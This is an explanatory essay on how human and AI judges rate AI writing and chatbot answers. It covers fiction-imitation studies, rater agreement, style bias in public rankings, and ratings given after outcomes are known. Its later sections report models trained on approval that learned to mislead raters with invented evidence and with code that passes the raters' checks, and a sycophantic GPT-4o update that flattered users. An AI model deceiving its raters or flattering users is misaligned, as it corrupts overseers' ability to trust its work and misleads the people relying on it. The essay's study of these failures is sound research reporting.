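A model that predicts readers' opinions well may still write badly, so only a direct comparison can show whether people prefer its writing to an expert's. In blind tests of short fiction, general readers have often preferred the AI version. Readers with professional training strongly preferred human writing to ordinary chatbots' writing, but they preferred the AI's writing when researchers trained a model on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

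### How an unreliable judge can improve writing

People can often recognise a good story that they couldn't have written, so a developer can use their opinions to get better writing from a model, even if those opinions are unreliable.

Suppose a model writes 16 drafts of a story and a judge picks a favourite. Assume the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve and the judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.5. The highest of 16 scores is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Because the correlation is 0.5, the chosen draft's quality is on average half as far above the mean, or about 0.88 standard deviations. A draft at that level is better than 81% of the model's drafts. The table gives the same figure for other judges and numbers of drafts.

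| Correlation between the judge's scores and quality | Best of 4 drafts | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 64% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 81% | 90% |
| 1 (a perfect judge) | 85% | 96% | 99% |

A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of the writing would pick the better of two drafts two-thirds of the time. Two such judges with independent errors would agree on 58% of pairs, about as often as the designers who compared AI-made posters and logos. Using their choices to select drafts would still improve the writing considerably.

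These gains are relative to the model's own drafts, and a weak model's best drafts may still be poor. A developer can then train the model on the chosen drafts, which raises the average quality of its drafts, and repeat the process.

Repetition also amplifies the judge's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.5, quality accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the judge's scores. If the other three-quarters is random, it has no lasting effect. But suppose it comes entirely from a consistent preference for ornate prose, which is unrelated to quality in these drafts. The chosen draft will be √0.75 × 1.77, or 1.53, standard deviations more ornate than average, but only 0.88 standard deviations better. Each round of training adds more ornament than quality. Once the prose is ornate enough to spoil the story, further training will make the writing worse while the judge's scores keep rising.

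### Learning from flawed examples

A model can also outperform people by imitating them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to continue written records of human chess games. One model learned from players rated up to 1,000 and another from players rated up to 1,300. Both reached ratings of about 1,500. A player rated 1,500 would normally take about 95% of the points against one rated 1,000.

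The models improved on the players by leaving out their blunders. Each model learned how often people choose each move in a given position. A model that picks moves with the same frequencies also copies the blunders, and the researchers proved that it can't outperform the best player it learned from. Nearly always picking the most probable move is in effect a majority vote, which removes blunders that few players would make. For the model that learned from the weakest players, this change raised the share of moves that a strong chess program ranked best, from 23% to 30%.

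The vote helps only if players make different mistakes. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not exceed that rating. Its training games were less varied, which the researchers think left fewer individual errors to cancel out. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) likewise says this kind of improvement requires uncorrelated errors, and adds that a model can also surpass its sources by combining what different specialists know. The chess researchers caution that their result shows only that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions beyond any human expert.

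Chess also has an outside standard, because better players win more games. Fiction has no equivalent. The most common choice may also be a worse guide in fiction than in chess, because the phrase most writers would use next may be a cliché, while the move most players would make is often sound.

### Trained writers against AI

The most detailed comparison of AI with expert writers comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 per excerpt, with no time limit. Each excerpt was up to 450 words and imitated one of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each one, the writers received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed description of the excerpt's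 content.

The researchers gave the same instructions to three AI models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also made 30 fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, each trained further on the complete works of one living author. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, and trained each version to write the passages from their descriptions. They excluded the original passages on which the writers had based their excerpts.

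Readers then chose between a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair twice, choosing the excerpt with the better overall quality and the one that better captured the author's style. For the style question, they also saw the author's original passage.

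| AI version | Readers | Question | Odds ratio | Chose the AI excerpt | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Expert | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted | Expert | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | General | Style | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Prompted | General | Quality | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Expert | Style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | Expert | Quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
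| Fine-tuned | General | Style | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned | General | Quality | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The percentages for the prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios. An odds ratio above 1 favours AI. These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are because the paper divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. For example, when readers choose AI 74% of the time, the ordinary odds are 2.8 to 1, but the paper's ratio is about 8.

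Expert readers preferred human writing to writing from prompted AI by nearly three to one on quality. After the AI was fine-tuned, they preferred its writing, clearly on style and narrowly on quality. The 95% confidence interval for the latter quality result runs from about 52% to 63%.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. The study also had 28 expert judges and 50 authors, so the paper probably describes the same experiment and doesn't independently confirm it. Its percentages may be higher because they count the majority verdict on each pair. In interviews, the expert writers said preferring AI writing had shaken their confidence in their own taste.

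The researchers improved the model's writing by fine-tuning it on books, without using any reader's opinion. This shows that a developer may be able to fix a weakness in a model's writing without first getting people to agree on what good writing is. The experiment doesn't show whether ratings alone could have taught a model to write this well.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing recognisable AI habits. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more AI-like. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning.

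Readers chose the fine-tuned model more than half the time for 29 of the 30 imitated authors on style and for 28 on quality. These counts combine both groups, but general readers cast about seven-eighths of the votes. The amount of text an author had published made little difference. Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, compared with about $25,000 for one of the writers to produce a manuscript of that length. The AI text would still need extensive editing to become a novel.

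The test was harder for the human writers in one respect, because they worked from 20 passages while the fine-tuned models had learned from everything the author had published. The writers were also imitating someone else's voice, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer AI writing to these writers' own stories or to the famous authors' own work. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, for a total of 30.

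### Clear preferences despite weak agreement

General readers barely agreed about the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts, with a kappa of 0.12, yet they chose AI 70% of the time. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so it would be zero if every reader had a 70% chance of choosing AI on every pair. Readers can therefore prefer a model's writing to experts' writing even when their agreement is low.

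Disagreement among readers does limit how large the win rate can be. A model's win rate can't exceed the best possible score for predicting one reader's choices, which an earlier section derived from the agreement rate. For the prompted excerpts, a kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers agreed on the better-written one about 55% of the time. The win rate could then be at most 66%, so the actual 57% is a larger lead than it would be among readers who always agreed. Random errors also shrink a lead, so a clear difference in quality can produce only a narrow win among careless readers.

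Experts agreed with one another much more than general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that the experts' agreement rose after fine-tuning, but their figures show that agreement on style fell from 0.58 to 0.54. They may have swapped the labels for style and quality in one condition.

### Why studies reach opposite conclusions

Other comparisons of human and AI stories have produced very different results. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five of them, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total. The table shows how often readers preferred the AI text in four of the five.

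| Texts | AI models | Human writers | Readers | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses of about 80 words | BART-large, a small model | Ordinary writers | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Comic stories about a fight with a pterodactyl | 12 models | Writing students | 10 writing students | 23.0% |
| Film synopses of about 600 words | GPT-4 | The novelist Patricio Pron | 6 literary experts | 13.1% |
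| Short stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* authors | Critics and writers | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues suspected that the readers' tastes explained much of this variation. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and changes in mood, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's choices from them. They then grouped readers by the features that mattered most to these predictions. One group was mostly general readers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other was mostly experts, whose choices depended more on the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences, rhetorical devices and shifts in mood.

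However, the comparisons also differed in their AI models and human writers. The business students read work by a small model and ordinary writers, while the literary experts compared GPT-4 with a professional novelist. In the pterodactyl test, the overall 23% figure combines strong and weak models, and GPT-4's stories scored higher than the human ones on most criteria. The analysis of features has a similar problem, because a feature can seem important to a reader only if it varied among the texts that person read. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes.

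The experiment with imitated authors gives stronger evidence that the choice of readers matters, because both groups judged the same pairs. General readers chose the prompted AI excerpt as better written 57% of the time, and experts did so only 27% of the time. A developer's conclusion about whether AI wrote better than trained writers would therefore depend on which group they consulted. The experts' closer agreement doesn't show who was right. They may have better judgement, or their graduate programmes may have taught them to value the same things.

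### Newer tests, longer texts and AI labels

In March 2026, the New York Times published a blind quiz with pairs of human and AI passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and that 54% preferred the AI text. People who chose to take a newspaper quiz may not be typical readers, but the result is close to the 57% that general readers gave the prompted models.

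Human writing has done better in a test with longer texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers of fiction compared a professional translation with an AI translation of an 8,000-word book excerpt. They preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%) when reading closely and in 19 of 30 (63%) when reading for immersion, though the second result could be due to chance. A translator doesn't have to invent a plot, so these results are weak evidence of whether AI can sustain a long story of its own.

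All the automatic measures in that study, including AI judges, favoured the AI translations. A developer who used them to choose between the two versions would have picked the one readers liked less. Using a judge's scores to select writing improves it only if better writing gets higher scores.

Blind tests also leave out the effect of knowing who wrote a text. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, participants who believed a machine had written ChatGPT's poems and stories rated them lower. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026), which apparently describes the same research, reports that people also found AI-assisted writing less authentic and enjoyable when the content was identical. Mehrotra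 (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, describes another study in which readers often rated AI stories above human ones until they learned who had written them. A high win rate in a blind test may therefore overstate how many people would choose AI writing labeled as such.

### Whether preference training narrows style

Choosing the best of several drafts makes a model's writing more uniform, even if the judge is good. When a judge picks the best of 16 drafts, the chosen drafts' scores vary only about half as much as those of all the drafts. If preference training has a similar effect, it could steer a model towards a narrow range of reliably popular choices.

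Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, looked for this narrowing in 28 language models by giving each one the beginning of a published story and comparing the author's next sentence with the model's. Sui measured surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each word or part of a word. By this measure, the authors' sentences were two to four times as surprising as the models'.

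Some of that gap is inevitable, since a model tends to assign high probability to its own sentences. To reduce this problem, Sui also measured how much the preceding story helped to predict each sentence. It helped more with the models' sentences than with the authors'. This difference was 25% to 30% larger in creative writing than in essays or news.

The gap in surprise usually grew when developers turned a basic language model into a chatbot. For the basic version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the authors' sentences in *New Yorker* stories were 2.2 times as surprising as the model's own. For the chatbot version, they were 3.9 times as surprising. But the gap barely changed for Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew by 38% in the smallest model and only 8% in the largest, so narrowing may be less of a problem in larger models.

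Developers usually train chatbots on example answers as well as preferences, and Sui's comparison can't separate their effects. Marco and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, in which training on human preferences lowered a measure of originality by about 30%. A text scores lower on that measure when a program can piece together more of it from phrases already on the web.

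Less predictable writing isn't necessarily better. In Sui's data, the average correlation between surprise and quality was only 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for the models' sentences, so surprise explained at most about 1% of the variation in quality. In about a third of cases, quality peaked at a high level of surprise and fell as surprise increased further. The quality scores came from a reward model trained on experts' preferences, not from people who read these stories.

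Recent models still have recognisable styles. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes a test with stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The paper contrasts this with several 2026 studies that found AI writing becoming more alike. Both findings could be correct if each company's models write in a narrow range of styles and those ranges differ slightly. That pattern could arise because companies train on different raters' preferences or combine them differently, or because their other training data differs.

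## When raters share a mistake: evidence from deployed chatbots

If most raters favour longer, more confident or more flattering answers, they will mostly vote the same way, and a model trained on their votes will give such answers whether or not they are better.

Computer code shows the problem clearly, because automatic tests can establish whether a program works. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had students with programming experience judge whether AI-written programs were correct. The students' judgments correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the test results. If two students' judgments had only correctness in common, they would correlate at 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, so more than half of the 0.63 came from something else. The students usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so most of them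 would miss a bug that appeared only on harder inputs.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

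OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't report how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

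The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over concerns like the testers', even when user trials go well.

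A bigger trial would not have caught the problem, because the users' approval was misleading. The testers' unease was a better guide, though this is a single case. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless.

The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. That is true, but differences in taste don't explain why the trial went well. If the only problem had been that some people like flattery and others don't, the trial users should have been divided.

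### Whether people rate flattery and persuasive errors higher

Experiments support OpenAI's suspicion that people reward agreeable answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the person asking for advice was in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that sided with either that person or the readers. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or critical chatbot for eight turns.

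Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also became surer that they were in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They became 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

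Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the study doesn't show how often people would pick the flattering one from a pair. It had no neutral replies. It judged the imagined disputes by a vote of Reddit readers who had nothing at stake, and nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. The study is therefore stronger evidence that flattery raises ratings than that it made these participants wrong.

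Wen and colleagues' earlier experiment used tasks that did have right answers. They trained small language models to win human approval, then paid people to judge the models' work, with a bonus for judging correctly. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, raters had ten minutes to check a program written by a model.

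| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Answers likely to win votes on a public chatbot site | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions | Arguments likely to convince readers of similar passages | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

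The models' work was hardly more correct after training. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write harder-to-read programs that passed the raters' own tests. In the second row, raters ended up less accurate than chance.

The models were weak by current standards, and the raters were in a hurry. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The exact error rates probably wouldn't carry over to other conditions, but developers also collect many of their ratings from people who have no time to check.

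People may not penalise factual errors much even without such training. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), collected ratings of deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors scored better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

### Length and formatting in public rankings

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a request to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site's operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. In 2024 they began to adjust it for style, using a method set out in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). For length alone, the formula becomes

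P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γd)),

where d is the difference in length, measured in standard deviations, and γ is the effect of length, which the operators estimate from the votes together with the models' scores. The full version has similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. The adjusted ranking uses only the scores, r, so a model no longer gets credit for wins that the formula attributes to style.

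Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249. If two models were equally good, the one whose answer was one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) compared how answer length and accuracy affected about 115,000 of the site's votes from 2024 and 2025. An AI judge scored each answer's accuracy out of 10. The table shows how an average user would vote if the two answers were otherwise the same.

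| First answer | Second answer | First answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10 | Accuracy of 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 | Accuracy of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | Shorter | 60% |
| Includes a table | No table | 54% |

Voters do tend to vote against answers with serious errors, but by these estimates, an answer that scored 7 for accuracy would get about 52% of the votes against a perfectly accurate one if it were one standard deviation longer. The AI judge's mistakes probably make accuracy look less important to voters than it is, since a second AI judge put only 81% of answers in the same broad band of accuracy.

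In the same study, only 9% of users prefer shorter answers, but 42% prefer answers without tables and 46% dislike emoji. This suggests that tables and emoji are largely matters of taste, which a developer could adapt to each user, while the preference for longer answers is common enough to push nearly every user's votes in the same direction.

Tone also affects votes. In Chen, Chiang and colleagues' *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Most of that advantage may come from other differences between the answers, because when the researchers adjusted for both tone and length, tone had a much smaller effect.

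Developers can tune a model to these preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the ranking. The ranking's operators described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the model dropped from second place to fifth with the style adjustment switched on. A bias can also enter a model by accident. *From Lists to Emojis* found that adding biased data amounting to less than 1% of the total was enough to give a reward model a significant preference for a format.

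Removing careless voters won't solve this problem. In September 2025, the operators began discarding votes from people who seemed to vote arbitrarily, according to their *Leaderboard Changelog*. That reduces random error, but careful voters who like long answers will still vote for them.

### Whether adjusted rankings are more accurate

Adjusting for style assumes that style is separate from quality, but a longer answer may be better because it is more complete. LMSYS acknowledged that its method can't separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness.

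In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) checked adjusted rankings against tests of ability. They used 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Answers that were longer, used bold text or had a more varied vocabulary won more often. When they adjusted for these and other features of the writing, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48.

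The adjusted ranking correlated less closely than the original with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of AI ability (0.635 compared with 0.717). If the adjustment had removed only bias, the correlation should have risen. A simpler adjustment for formatting alone gave 0.703, and its difference from the original could easily be due to chance. Perhaps more capable models also structure their answers better, and the adjustment penalises them for it. But the index doesn't measure everything that makes an answer useful, so the result doesn't show that the original ranking was right. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

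An earlier paper, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), corrected an AI judge's preferences for length, which raised the correlation between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This seems to favour adjustment, but it shows only that the judge agreed more with Chatbot Arena's voters, who also favour long answers, not that it became more accurate. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges have biases of their own, putting style above factual accuracy and safety.

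### Getting judgments better than a quick vote

Developers have several ways to improve on quick votes, but for many of them there is better evidence that they raise agreement than that they raise accuracy. Written criteria are one example. In the *Safe RLHF* study, crowdworkers agreed more when they were asked about helpfulness and safety separately, but this doesn't show that they were right more often. In *Style Over Substance*, scoring several qualities separately improved AI judges' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations. Raters who don't know that a statement is false can't mark it down, even if the form clearly asks about accuracy.

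Criteria seem to help more when raters can look things up. In the tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier, a reward model improved much more when raters had search engines and other tools as well as criteria. But those tests measured the model's accuracy, not the raters'. Looking things up also adds time to every pair.

Specialists can share mistakes too. Wen and colleagues' raters had relevant skills. Students of computing or electronics judged the programs, and most of those who judged the reading questions described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Training the model still made both groups easier to mislead. OpenAI's expert testers did better with GPT-4o, perhaps because they had spent a long time with the model and were looking for faults in its behaviour.

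A developer could also have another AI model write a critique of each answer for raters to read. This should work best when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, if the critique names an input that crashes a program, the rater can try it in seconds. When raters can't check the critique themselves, they may only replace one mistaken belief with another. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters read an AI-written argument, which made them less accurate as the model learned to win approval. Liu and colleagues let their raters consult both AI models and search engines, but their results don't show how much each helped.

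Giving people more time can change their answers considerably. The answer key for the reading questions came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. Raters had three minutes, about a fifth of the time they would have needed to read the whole passage. Even before the models learned to be persuasive, these raters disagreed with the key more than 40% of the time.

Slower judgments don't guarantee a better model, however. The reward model in the second row of the table above was trained on judgments made without a time limit, yet the chatbot trained on it misled raters more than the one trained on ordinary votes. The reward model may have predicted those careful judgments poorly, leaving errors for the chatbot to exploit. Discussion made the researchers in the early summarisation study agree more, but there was no answer key to show whether it also made them more accurate.

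People may pay less attention to formatting the longer they use a chatbot. In the French votes, one standard deviation more bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 3.1% after several. Vocabulary mattered almost as much in the longer conversations as in the short ones. This is weak evidence, because people chose whether to continue, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

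### Ratings after the outcome is known

The clearest improvement comes from asking people to rate advice after they learn how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people who used a chatbot to shop for products. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, then again after those who bought something had learned whether it met their requirement.

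One version of the chatbot had learned from immediate ratings, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome. An AI model gave the ratings during training, but real people took part in the final test.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
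| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A purchase that failed the requirement was worth −1, buying nothing was worth 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product was worth 1. By this measure, people who used the first chatbot would have done slightly better on average if they had bought nothing. Yet the immediate ratings of the two versions were nearly the same, and slightly higher for the worse one.

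A person who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by exaggerating. Rating a simulated outcome instead removes the incentive to exaggerate, if the outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. Simulation also avoids the wait for real results, which could take months for career or medical advice. But the shopping advice was easy to judge because there was a simple requirement to check. Many decisions have no such test, and a simulation of a complicated decision might be wrong.

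### When no outside standard exists

Suppose a model designs a poster that every rater considers worse than a conventional one, and no later result, such as a rise in ticket sales, can settle whether the raters are right. The poster may have merits that they missed, or it may be bad. The votes are the same either way, so nobody can use them to show that the model was right. If the developer trains the model on those votes, the model will learn to stop making such posters.

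One reply is to use people's considered judgment as the standard, so that a model is right against the consensus if it makes the choice people would make with more time, better information and a chance to hear objections. A developer could test this by recording the model's choice and the raters' first votes, letting the raters live with both posters for a month, and then asking them again. If most of them now preferred the model's poster, the model would have been right by this standard even though every rater had first voted the other way.

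The answer key for the reading questions already does roughly this, since it treats the verdict of unhurried readers as correct. OpenAI also relied on considered judgment when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. It decided that the model's behaviour went against the company's published principles, even though the first users had liked it. OpenAI's account doesn't report any measured harm to users.

But people don't always agree after reflection. When Peng and colleagues had raters reconsider the most divisive phone screens, the raters kept nearly all their choices, though they could see their earlier answers. If people still disagree after a fairer test, there is no single considered judgment for a model to match, and the disagreement is probably a matter of taste. Some people may also have no settled view.

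A more serious difficulty is that a persuasive model can influence how raters reflect. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants discussed a real conflict with a chatbot for eight turns, and those who had the flattering chatbot came away more convinced that they had been right. Participants often described such chatbots as "objective" or "fair". If their opinions after the conversation counted as considered judgments, the flattering chatbot would pass the test because it had flattered them.

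The model under test therefore shouldn't control what raters hear. Researchers could give some raters the best case for the model's poster and others an equally skilful case for the conventional one. If each group came to prefer the poster it had heard praised, that would show only that people can be persuaded. If both groups came to prefer the model's poster, and still did months later, persuasion would be a less likely explanation.

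Careful people can also share a mistake that no amount of thought would reveal. For centuries, many doctors who had thought hard about bleeding patients still did it. Doctors could eventually compare how many patients recovered with and without the treatment, but there is no equivalent comparison for a poster. If people still rejected the model's design after considering it fairly, it might be the better one, but they would have no way to know.
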